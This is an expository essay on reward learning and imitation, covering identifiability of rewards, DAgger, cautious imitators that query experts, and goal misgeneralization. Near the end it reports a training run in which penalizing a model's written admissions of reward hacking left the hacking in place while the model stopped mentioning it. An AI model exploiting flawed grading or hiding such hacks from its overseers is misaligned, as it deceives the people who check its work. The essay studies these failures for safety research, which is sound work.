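In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) assess ambiguity about the reward by how the reward will be used. The ambiguity is harmless if every reward that fits the data would give the same result in that use. For example, an engineer who only wants an optimal policy for the original fork can use Ruth's reward in place of Karl's.

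The ambiguity can do a great deal of harm in a different environment. Suppose someone swaps the destinations, so that turning right leads to A. Nobody turned right and arrived at A in the original environment, so the data don't constrain the reward for doing so. A reward of 1 for turning right, wherever the road leads, fits all the demonstrations, but a learner maximizing it would go to A after the swap.

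Skalse and colleagues prove a general version. For any true reward and any two sets of dynamics, one for learning and one for deployment, a learned reward can look the same as the true reward in the learning environment and still have any expected value in deployment wherever the dynamics differ. The result holds for finite, fully observed environments, even with unlimited data, and it covers any data that can be computed from the long-run values of actions, including expert policies. But it depends on letting the reward vary with the next state as well as with the current state and action. An engineer who can justify a narrower class of rewards avoids this version of the problem.

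Preferences can supply information that demonstrations lack. Skalse and colleagues consider a person who compares pieces of runs, including empty pieces, and makes random errors in a known pattern. Unlimited comparisons determine the reward for every transition that can occur. At the fork, an engineer could leave the road open and ask Karl whether he would rather go to A or not move. *CRED* (2026) combines comparisons with changed environments by having a robot choose the environment in which the person's comparison will reveal the most about their reward.

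### Experiments in altered worlds

Amin and Singh ask how much an experimenter could learn if she could set the dynamics freely. At the fork, she could make going right lead to C with probability q and to nothing otherwise. Karl goes right when q is above 0.5 and left when it is below, so each choice halves the range of possible values for A. After seven queries, she knows A's value to within 1/128.

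Their full algorithm does this for many states at once. It first compares states in pairs to find the best and the worst, then compares each remaining state with a gamble between those two. The number of experiments needed to learn the rewards of d states to within ε is proportional to log(d/ε). For 1,000 states and an accuracy of 1%, that is roughly 27 experiments. But each experiment reveals the expert's choice in all 1,000 states, and she has to plan perfectly in every artificial world she enters. The rewards must also depend only on the state and can't all be equal.

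Real experimenters have fewer options, so Amin and Singh also simulated one who could only add walls to a maze of 100 squares. One square was worth 10 to the agent, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. If an agent always takes the shortest path to the best square, an observer can't tell whether it also values another square on the way. Observing the agent in a single maze left an error of more than 5 in the estimated value of at least one square, even in the most favorable of 100 mazes. Their method picks each new maze to rule out as many of the remaining candidate rewards as possible.

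Cao and colleagues prove that observing the same noisy expert under two sets of dynamics, or two discount factors, determines the reward up to a constant, provided that no two value functions, other than constants, could account for the same behavior in both environments. This would distinguish Karl from Lena. If the environments differ only slightly, however, small errors in estimating the policies produce large errors in the reward.

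The choice of environment therefore matters. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) describes two grid worlds with the same features and different layouts. A reward learned in one works in both, but even unlimited feedback in the other leaves the reward ambiguous, which can cause failures in the first. However, the engineer may not need to determine the reward completely. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2022 proof that a reward is guaranteed to transfer without being fully identified if the dynamics are sufficiently independent.

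Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a procedure for choosing where to query. A robotics laboratory can cheaply change an object's weight or friction, but each demonstration takes a skilled operator's time. The method works in two phases:

1. It asks for demonstrations in each available environment in turn, until its estimate of the reward is reliable.
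2. It then queries the environment that would reveal the most about the parts of the reward it still knows least about, updates the estimate and repeats.

The learner can find out a lot about part of the reward from an environment where a small change in that part would noticeably change the expert's behavior. An error in that part would also make the learner perform badly there, so the environments where the learner would do worst are the ones most worth querying.

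Villin and colleagues prove that the largest loss across the available environments shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n after n rounds, regardless of the number of environments. In other environments, some error may remain however much the expert is queried. The proof assumes a finite environment, a reward that is a weighted sum of known features, and an optimal expert whose level of randomness the engineer knows. In their experiments, the method learned an equally transferable reward with up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives.

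DAgger and the search method of de Haan and colleagues query the expert only about the environment in which the learner already acts, while the method of Villin and colleagues also chooses which environment to ask about.

### Experts who err

All of these results assume that the engineer knows how the expert turns her wishes into actions. Suppose Ruth is more careless than Karl, with λ = 0.5 instead of 0.25. She then goes right with odds of 7 to 1, like Karl, so the engineer can't tell indifference to A from carelessness without knowing λ. The engineer can still tell Ruth and Karl apart by adding a toll or closing a road, as long as their mistakes are random.

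Systematic mistakes are worse. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person as a pair (p, R), where p is a planner that converts a reward into a policy and R is her reward function. An observer sees only the policy p(R). The paper proves that for every policy and every reward, there is a planner that produces that policy from that reward. The proof takes one line, because the planner can ignore the reward and always produce the observed policy.

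Karl's left turn at the closed road might therefore mean that he likes A, or that he hates A and reliably chooses what he hates. Observing him in more altered worlds doesn't settle which, because the second explanation fits whatever he does in them.

Most people would reject the second explanation as needlessly complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair, and show that this preference for simplicity doesn't help. Three absurd explanations are among the simplest that fit any policy:

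- the person wants nothing, and her planner produces the policy anyway;
- she wants only to perform exactly the actions she performs;
- she wants to avoid those actions, and always does the opposite of what she wants.

Reversing both the reward and the planner also leaves the complexity almost unchanged. The proof assumes finite sets of actions, a known policy and environment, and a programming language that expresses a few basic operations briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for the conjecture that a sensible account of a person's aims and biases would be much longer than these absurd ones.

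They conclude that an engineer needs normative assumptions about what counts as roughly rational behavior or a plausible aim, and that observation alone can't supply them. People constantly make such assumptions about each other and often agree. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, likewise treat a wrong model of human behavior as a separate difficulty from the ambiguity of the reward. Modest errors can be tolerable, though. Villin and colleagues show that their guarantees still hold for an imperfect expert, with an added error proportional to how far she falls short of optimal.

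*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) illustrates a useful assumption of this kind. A person who demonstrates a task may overlook a feature she cares about, and ordinary inverse reinforcement learning would infer that it matters little to her. The robot therefore draws her attention to the feature and asks for more demonstrations. It assumes that her reward is the same in both sets of demonstrations but that she attends to different features. An experiment that varied only the inputs would have correctly shown that the feature had no effect on her original actions, but this would not mean that she didn't care about it.

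### Does an imitating policy have an objective?

Perhaps a policy trained only to imitate has no objective of its own, and so can't share the expert's. Asking whether the policy shares Karl's objective would then make no more sense than asking whether a recording of his voice does. Armstrong and Mindermann's first absurd explanation, a planner that produces its policy without any objective, seems to describe a cloned policy exactly.

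The strength of this objection depends on what it takes to have a goal. On a dispositional account, a system has a goal if it is disposed to act in ways that the goal would explain, across a wide range of circumstances. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, take this approach from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A bear hibernates as if it believed that cold weather makes food scarce, and this description helps predict what bears will do as the climate changes, whatever is going on in the bear's head.

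The evidence for a dispositional goal has to come from altered worlds, and the observer has to make her predictions in advance, because she can always explain a policy's behavior afterwards by attributing to it a goal of doing exactly that. A policy with Karl's objective should go left when the road to C closes, take a detour to C if one opens, and switch to A when the chance of reaching C falls below one half. The policy with one row does none of this, so the objection holds for it. A cloned policy that passed such tests in worlds absent from its training data would have Karl's objective in the dispositional sense, even though it had learned only by imitation.

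Knowing that an AI passed a few tests may not be enough to predict how it will do on the next one. Bellot and colleagues describe a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, knows exactly how each works in its training environment, and aims for the best average outcome. Treatment 1 succeeds for 60% of patients and treatment 0 for 40%, so it chooses treatment 1. In a new setting, all patients also take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure. Under one internal model of the disease, treatment 1 would succeed for 80% of them and treatment 0 for 20%. Under another, treatment 1 would succeed for 40% and treatment 0 for 80%. Both models fit everything in the training environment, so an observer who knows the AI's goal still can't tell which treatment it will choose without also knowing which model it believes.

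Bellot and colleagues derive the conditions under which an observer can rule out at least one choice in the new environment. They assume that the agent maximizes its expected utility according to some causal model, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in training. The observer is more likely to be able to rule out a choice if the new situation was common in training.

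On a stricter, representational account, a system has a goal only if something inside it represents the outcome and guides its choice of action because it represents that outcome. Behavior alone can't establish this, because a table with a row for every situation in every world would behave exactly like Karl without representing the value of anything. To test for this, an engineer would have to find an internal quantity that stands for the value of A and then change it. If she lowered it from 0.5 to 0, the policy should become indifferent at the closed road, stop accepting A in place of a 40% chance of C, and still go right at the open fork. Reading A's value off the network's activity would be weaker evidence, because the network might carry that information without using it.

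The two accounts can also differ in the other direction. A network might represent the value of each place correctly but plan so badly that it seldom reaches the one with the highest value. It would have the goal on the representational account, but the dispositional evidence for it would be poor.

Neither account rules out that a network trained by imitation could have a goal. Ng and Russell recommended inferring rewards partly because a reward function often describes behavior much more briefly than a policy does. If demonstrations cover many different worlds, a network of limited size might reproduce them more easily by representing what the expert wants than by storing what she does in each case. At a single fork, the network would gain nothing by representing the goal, since one row is as short as any description of Karl's wishes.

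A learner trained by inverse reinforcement learning is designed to store a reward function and plan with it, so it comes closer to meeting the representational requirement. An engineer can read and edit that function. But if the learner observed Karl only at the open fork and used the widest-margin rule, it would store Ruth's reward function.

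## Do corrections only patch the failures that were observed?

Suppose an engineer has corrected the car at the light until it pulls away on every green, and it then meets a light that is stuck on red. A human driver would wait, decide that the light is broken, check for cross traffic and edge across. The car's behavior depends on which rule it has learned. The rule could be "go when the light is green," "go when cross traffic has stopped" or "go when the car in the next lane goes." All three produce the same behavior at nearly every working junction, so the corrections may not have determined which one the car follows.

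This suggests a general argument that corrections only patch the failures someone has seen:

1. A correction gives the expert's action only in states that a person or a rule selected.
2. Policies that pursue different goals can agree in all of those states.
3. Training does not reliably favor the policy that pursues the expert's objective.

If all this is true, an engineer has reason to trust a corrected policy only in situations similar to those where it was corrected. The car may still do the right thing at the stuck light by luck.

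### How corrections reach the states they cover

The argument applies well to takeovers, which happen only when someone notices a fault. It applies less well to DAgger, whose labels and guarantee cover all the states the learner reaches, so the labels can fix a fault nobody foresaw.

The guarantee concerns the average error, though, which can hide failures in rare situations. Suppose one light in 10,000 is stuck, and the policy always does the wrong thing there. This adds only 0.01 percentage points to its error rate per junction, too little for most tests to detect. If the city's control system then breaks down and one light in 20 gets stuck, the same policy will err at 5% of junctions because of stuck lights alone.

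In general, if no state becomes more than C times as common as before, an error rate of ε can grow to at most Cε. In this example C is 500. If the new world contains states that never came up before, no finite C exists and DAgger's bound no longer applies.

The guarantee also assumes that the engineer can start again after a failure. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) point out in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* that all earlier formal work on imitation made this assumption. It holds for a driving policy that gets a new car after every crash, but not for one with a single car, or for a sales representative who deals with clients by email, since nobody can restart a relationship with a client.

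### Asking when models of the expert disagree

Cohen and colleagues designed a learner for worlds that never restart. It has no separate training phase. At every step it either acts or hands the decision to the expert:

1. The learner starts with a list of possible models of the expert. Each model gives a probability for every action after every history, and each has a prior weight.
2. Whenever the expert acts, the learner updates the weights by Bayes' rule. It doesn't count its own actions as evidence, so it avoids self-delusion.
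3. It keeps the models it takes seriously. A model qualifies if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it, where α is a small number.
4. For each action, the learner finds the lowest probability that any of these models assigns, and takes the action with that probability.
5. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, the learner asks the expert, who picks the action.

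Suppose the learner considers two models plausible. At an ordinary green light, both assign a probability of 0.99 to "go" and 0.01 to "wait," so no probability is left for asking. At the stuck light, one model assigns 0.9 to "wait" and 0.1 to "go," while the other assigns 0.2 and 0.8. The learner then waits with probability 0.2, goes with probability 0.1 and asks with probability 0.7.

As the argument says, a rule still selects the states, but it selects those where the plausible hypotheses about the expert predict different actions, so nobody has to see a failure first. De Haan and colleagues' search also queries the expert where candidate policies disagree, but only about states that the candidates have already reached by acting.

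In a toy test, the expert is a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. The learner considers about half a million models of the agent's choices, and a client quits if the recommendations clearly stop matching his tastes. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the learner consulted the agent about 487 times per run, and no client quit. A client wants a recommendation at only three steps in eight, so the learner consulted the agent on about 4% of the requests.

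Cohen and colleagues also prove bounds that hold for any environment. Let w be the prior weight of the correct model and k the number of actions:

- with probability at least 1 − α/w, the correct model always stays among those the learner takes seriously;
- the cubes of the query probabilities, added up over all time, have an expected total of at most kα⁻³(24/w + 12).

Since this total is finite, queries become rarer, though they may never stop. Another theorem shows that if an event would be extremely unlikely with the expert in control throughout, it is also unlikely with the learner in control, provided the correct model stays among the serious ones. This applies to disasters, and the engineer doesn't have to list them in advance.

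The bounds are extremely loose, however. With two actions, a prior weight of 0.01 for the correct model, and α = 0.001, the bound on a disaster in even a single step falls below 100% only if the expert would cause it with a probability below about 10⁻⁷³⁰⁰. The theorem shows that this kind of caution works in principle, but it can't be used to certify a real system. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the dependence on w is a weakness.

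The results also require a correct model on the list and a well-chosen α, and the engineer has to estimate w to choose α well. The disaster theorem additionally requires the world to respond to an action the same way whether the learner or the expert chose it. Having a correct model on the list is probably the hardest requirement to meet. If every model on the list waits at a red light forever, the learner will too, without asking the expert.

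In practice, an engineer might train several networks and query the expert when they disagree. Cohen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a similar rule made an imitator more robust. But networks trained on the same demonstrations can all learn the same shortcut. Several copycat policies at a green light, for example, would all keep braking, so the expert would not be queried.

### What a robust policy has to know

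Two policies with different goals can easily agree on ordinary roads, but less easily as situations become more varied. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove how much an agent must know if it does well across enough varied situations. Their agent observes some facts about the world, makes a decision, and receives a utility that depends on the decision and the state of the world. An experimenter shifts the world by setting variables or changing their values by a fixed rule. The agent's regret is the most utility any policy could get in the shifted world minus the utility the agent gets.

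Suppose we know an agent's policy under every such shift and every random mixture of shifts, and the agent's regret is always zero. Richens and Everitt prove that, for almost all tasks, we can then reconstruct the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables that affect the utility. If the regret is small but not zero, the reconstruction is approximately right. Its error grows in proportion to the regret, and it may omit weak causal links.

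Richens and Everitt look for the points where the agent changes its decision, as the experimenter did with Karl at the fork. But they start from a known utility and vary the mixture of shifts, so the mixture at which the agent switches reveals a probability in the world.

A policy that had only learned a shortcut would fail these tests. For example, one that brakes only when the dashboard indicator comes on would have high regret if someone disconnected the indicator. Good performance across enough altered environments is therefore evidence that a policy has learned more than a correlation.

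But the theorem assumes low regret, which corrections on ordinary roads don't establish. It also requires robustness to changes in every relevant variable. And it covers only tasks in which the agent's decision doesn't change the world, such as diagnosing a patient, so it doesn't apply to driving. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to tasks in which the decision does change the world. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a follow-up in which, according to its title, the result holds "even under mediation," the technical term for when decisions have such effects.

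Even a perfect causal model does not determine an agent's goal. Richens and Everitt also prove that someone with the correct model can work out the best policy for any utility function over the same variables. Drivers who want to avoid collisions, avoid fines or cause collisions could all use the same model. In one experiment they cite, researchers trained a network to predict legal moves in the board game Othello and found a representation of the board inside it. When they edited this representation, the predicted moves changed accordingly, even for boards outside the training data. The network had a model of the game, although nobody had trained it to win.

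An observer who knows neither the agent's utility nor its model of the world can mistake one for the other. If Karl turns left whenever the experimenter says the right-hand road works less than half the time, he may value A at 0.5 and believe the experimenter, or he may value A at 0.25 and believe the road works only half as often as the experimenter says.

Improving a policy's world model can even make matters worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a policy that plans with a world model and a biased estimate of the reward. The policy would pursue the wrong goal more competently if its world model were better.

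### Which goal training favors

The simplest rule that fits a set of examples is often not the intended one, as Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) showed in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents with a correct reward and then changed the environment. In goal misgeneralization, an agent keeps its skills in the new environment but uses them to pursue something other than the reward it was trained on. If the corrections cover many kinds of situation, though, the expert's own rule may well be the simplest one that fits them all, and perhaps training would favor it for that reason.

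| Environment | In training | In the test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun, reward for reaching a coin | Coin always at the right-hand end | Coin anywhere | Usually ran past the coin to the end |
| Maze, reward for reaching cheese | Cheese always in the upper right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the corner |
| Maze, reward for reaching a yellow line | Yellow line anywhere | A yellow gem and a red line | Chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials |
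| Maze, reward for opening chests with keys | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests |

In each case, the agent had learned a proxy, a goal that correlated with the reward during training. Langosco and colleagues suggest that proxies can be easier to learn because they depend on simpler features or provide more frequent feedback. In CoinRun, the coin still influenced the agents' behavior somewhat, since they missed it less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have.

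Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the agents much more likely to go for it. This counts against the idea that corrections work only near the states they cover, because a few examples changed the agents' behavior in many kinds of levels. But those examples separated the coin from the end of the level, and an engineer who doesn't know which proxy an agent has learned may not think to include them. Some variety also isn't always enough. When the researchers placed the cheese anywhere within a region around the corner, the agents kept using its location until the region was quite large.

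Langosco and colleagues would call the copycat's original fault a failure of capability rather than goal misgeneralization, because a car that sits at a green light is failing to do anything useful. Correcting the policy gives it the skills that goal misgeneralization requires. They consider misgeneralization potentially more dangerous, because an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal can bring about much worse states than an incompetent one. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) explicitly links both failures to mistaking a correlate for a cause, which can stop an agent from learning any purposeful behavior or give it the wrong purpose.

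### Later experiments and the effect of pretraining

A proxy is hard to detect if it rarely conflicts with the intended goal. Suppose the two conflict in one level in 1,000, and following the proxy there earns 1 less reward than the best policy would. The average loss is only 0.001, which might be too small for training to correct, but the regret on that level is 1. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that a policy can misgeneralize even if its average reward is close to the highest possible, but not if its worst-case regret is close to the smallest possible. In simulated grid worlds, ordinary training on random levels produced misgeneralization. Methods that train on levels with high regret were more robust, though they didn't always find the policy with the smallest worst-case regret.

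Broad pretraining is another reason for optimism, because a model trained on large amounts of human behavior may already have a good approximation of what people want. Corrections would then only have to make the model act on it. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, analyze an idealized model that contains a fixed set of policies and uses each with some probability. Reinforcement learning changes only these probabilities. They prove that the probability of any policy with less than the highest reward falls toward zero. If several policies tie for the highest reward, those that started out more likely increase their lead over the others.

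To see why, write w_i = exp(η_i) / Σ exp(η_j). Gradient ascent changes η_i at the rate w_i(r_i − r̄), where r_i is the reward of policy i and r̄ is the model's average reward. If policies 1 and 2 both earn the highest reward r*, then η₁ − η₂ grows at the rate

(w₁ − w₂)(r* − r̄)

This is positive if policy 1 is more likely than policy 2 and some worse policies remain. A similar calculation works for imitation if the two policies give the same answers in every labeled state and fit the labels better than the mixture does. So pretraining helps if it makes the expert's objective more likely than the shortcut at the start. If the shortcut is more likely at the start, corrections on which the two agree will widen the difference.

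Barzdukas and colleagues then built language models that were meant to fail. They trained a small model, Gemma 3 1B, to answer multiple-choice questions as one of two characters. Alice answered questions labeled A and refused those labeled B, while Bob did the opposite. Reinforcement learning on the A questions raised accuracy on them from 40% to 63% but lowered accuracy on the B questions from 40% to zero, even though the questions were the same apart from the label.

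In another experiment, the labels were years. Three policies answered questions up to 2024, 2025 and 2026 respectively, and refused later ones. In what Barzdukas and colleagues liken to a game of whack-a-mole, training on questions from 2025 and then on questions from 2026 fixed each year in turn, but accuracy on 2027 stayed at zero throughout.

The patching argument predicts exactly this pattern, but the researchers built it into the models. None of the three policies answered questions from 2027, so training could not select one that did. Their theorem suggests that if a fourth policy had answered questions from every year, the result would have depended on how likely that policy was at the start. Barzdukas and colleagues present the models as proof that such failures are possible and don't expect natural models to look much like them.

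Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied goals that nobody had built in. They trained 108 agents to find an object of a particular color and shape in a maze, such as a red cross. They then trained 96 of these agents a second time, some with the same goal and the rest with a different one. Afterward, they tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 episodes per pair.

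The agents had fairly consistent preferences, even though they never had to choose between two objects during training. Brown and Young gave each object a single score per agent. These scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often for about 90% of held-out pairs. Preferences from the first round of training persisted after the second. When the goals of the two rounds shared a feature, such as being red, agents valued the new goal's other feature less than they otherwise would have. A correction applied to a pretrained policy might likewise leave much of an earlier goal in place.

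Brown and Young's agents generally followed shape more than color, while those of Langosco and colleagues mostly followed color. So there may be no simple rule about which feature a network will prefer, but Brown and Young could predict their agents' preferences fairly accurately from each agent's training history.

None of these experiments tested a corrected copycat. Most of the agents were trained only with reinforcement learning. Barzdukas and colleagues' models first learned by imitation, but they didn't copy their own past actions, and no expert relabeled the states they reached. To test the question directly, researchers would need to correct a copycat policy with expert labels, then put it in situations where the expert's objective and a plausible proxy lead to different actions. The existing experiments show that correct training signals can produce the wrong goal, but they support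 the same claim about corrected copycats only by analogy.

### Teaching the reward instead

If action labels don't determine the goal, an engineer could try to teach the reward instead. She could show people pairs of driving clips, ask which they prefer, fit a reward function to their answers and train a policy to maximize it. Skalse and colleagues proved that comparisons can determine the reward, but their proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a known pattern of errors. Real people can give only a limited number of comparisons, and we don't know the pattern of their errors.

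Tien, He and colleagues (2022) found in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* that learned rewards also suffer from causal confusion. Irrelevant features, errors in people's stated preferences and missing information can all make it worse. A policy trained on a mistaken reward tends to move into situations unlike those that people compared, where the learned reward is high but the true reward is low.

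The dashboard indicator shows how this could happen. People prefer clips in which the car stops for pedestrians, and the indicator is on in those clips. The learned reward may therefore be higher when the indicator is on, and a policy can maximize it by holding the brake. The car then never moves, as with the copycat policy, but now because standing still earns a high reward.

Mistakes in a reward can do more damage than mistakes in a cloned policy, because a policy trained on a faulty reward learns to steer toward the states that the reward overvalues, whereas a cloned policy errs when it happens to reach the wrong state. The engineer can ask people to compare clips of the new policy and then refit the reward, much as DAgger relabels the learner's own states. But these comparisons, too, cover only the states that the current policy reaches. A learned reward does have the advantage that she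 can inspect it for signs of confusion, using methods that Tien and colleagues identify.

### A current case from reinforcement learning

A recent example comes from reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards and penalties and no expert supplies the correct action. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run at Google, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for reward hacking accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacks are solutions that exploit flaws in the grading instead of doing the task properly.

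Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), found that words related to hacking became 61% less frequent over the course of training, while the features of solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions.

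A grader that looks for admissions of hacking can't distinguish a model that has stopped hacking from one that has stopped mentioning it. Penalizing the admissions therefore suppressed them and left the hacking in place. Expert relabeling would have targeted the solutions instead, because the expert would have supplied a proper one for each task.

### When reliable behavior may be enough

Someone who owns a laundry-folding robot may not care about any of this. The shirts and the table change little from day to day, a bad fold wastes a minute, and a person can correct the robot when it fails. DAgger's guarantee covers such a task well because the robot keeps encountering the kinds of states it was trained on. Counting bad folds is also much easier than finding out what a robot is trying to achieve.

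The travel agent case supports this view. The learner never worked out why one client insisted on Michelin-starred restaurants. It learned only when to choose those restaurants and when to ask, which was enough to keep every client.

Continued correction can also restore a guarantee that has lapsed. If the owner buys a new kind of shirt, the error rate rises, and it falls again after she supplies more labels. Suppose the robot encounters 200 new kinds of situation in its lifetime, fails five times at each before the corrections work, and wastes a minute per failure. The failures would take up less than 17 hours in total. For a car, a single failure at a new kind of junction could kill someone, so correcting it afterwards is not enough. The car would have to detect that the junction was new and query an expert before acting, as Cohen and colleagues' learner is meant to do.

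The calculation for the laundry robot assumes that the owner notices each failure, that a correction for one striped shirt also works for the next, and that someone keeps supplying corrections after the robot becomes reliable. If corrections stop once takeovers become rare, as they may with *DeMaVLA*, the robot will remain reliable only while the laundry stays much the same.
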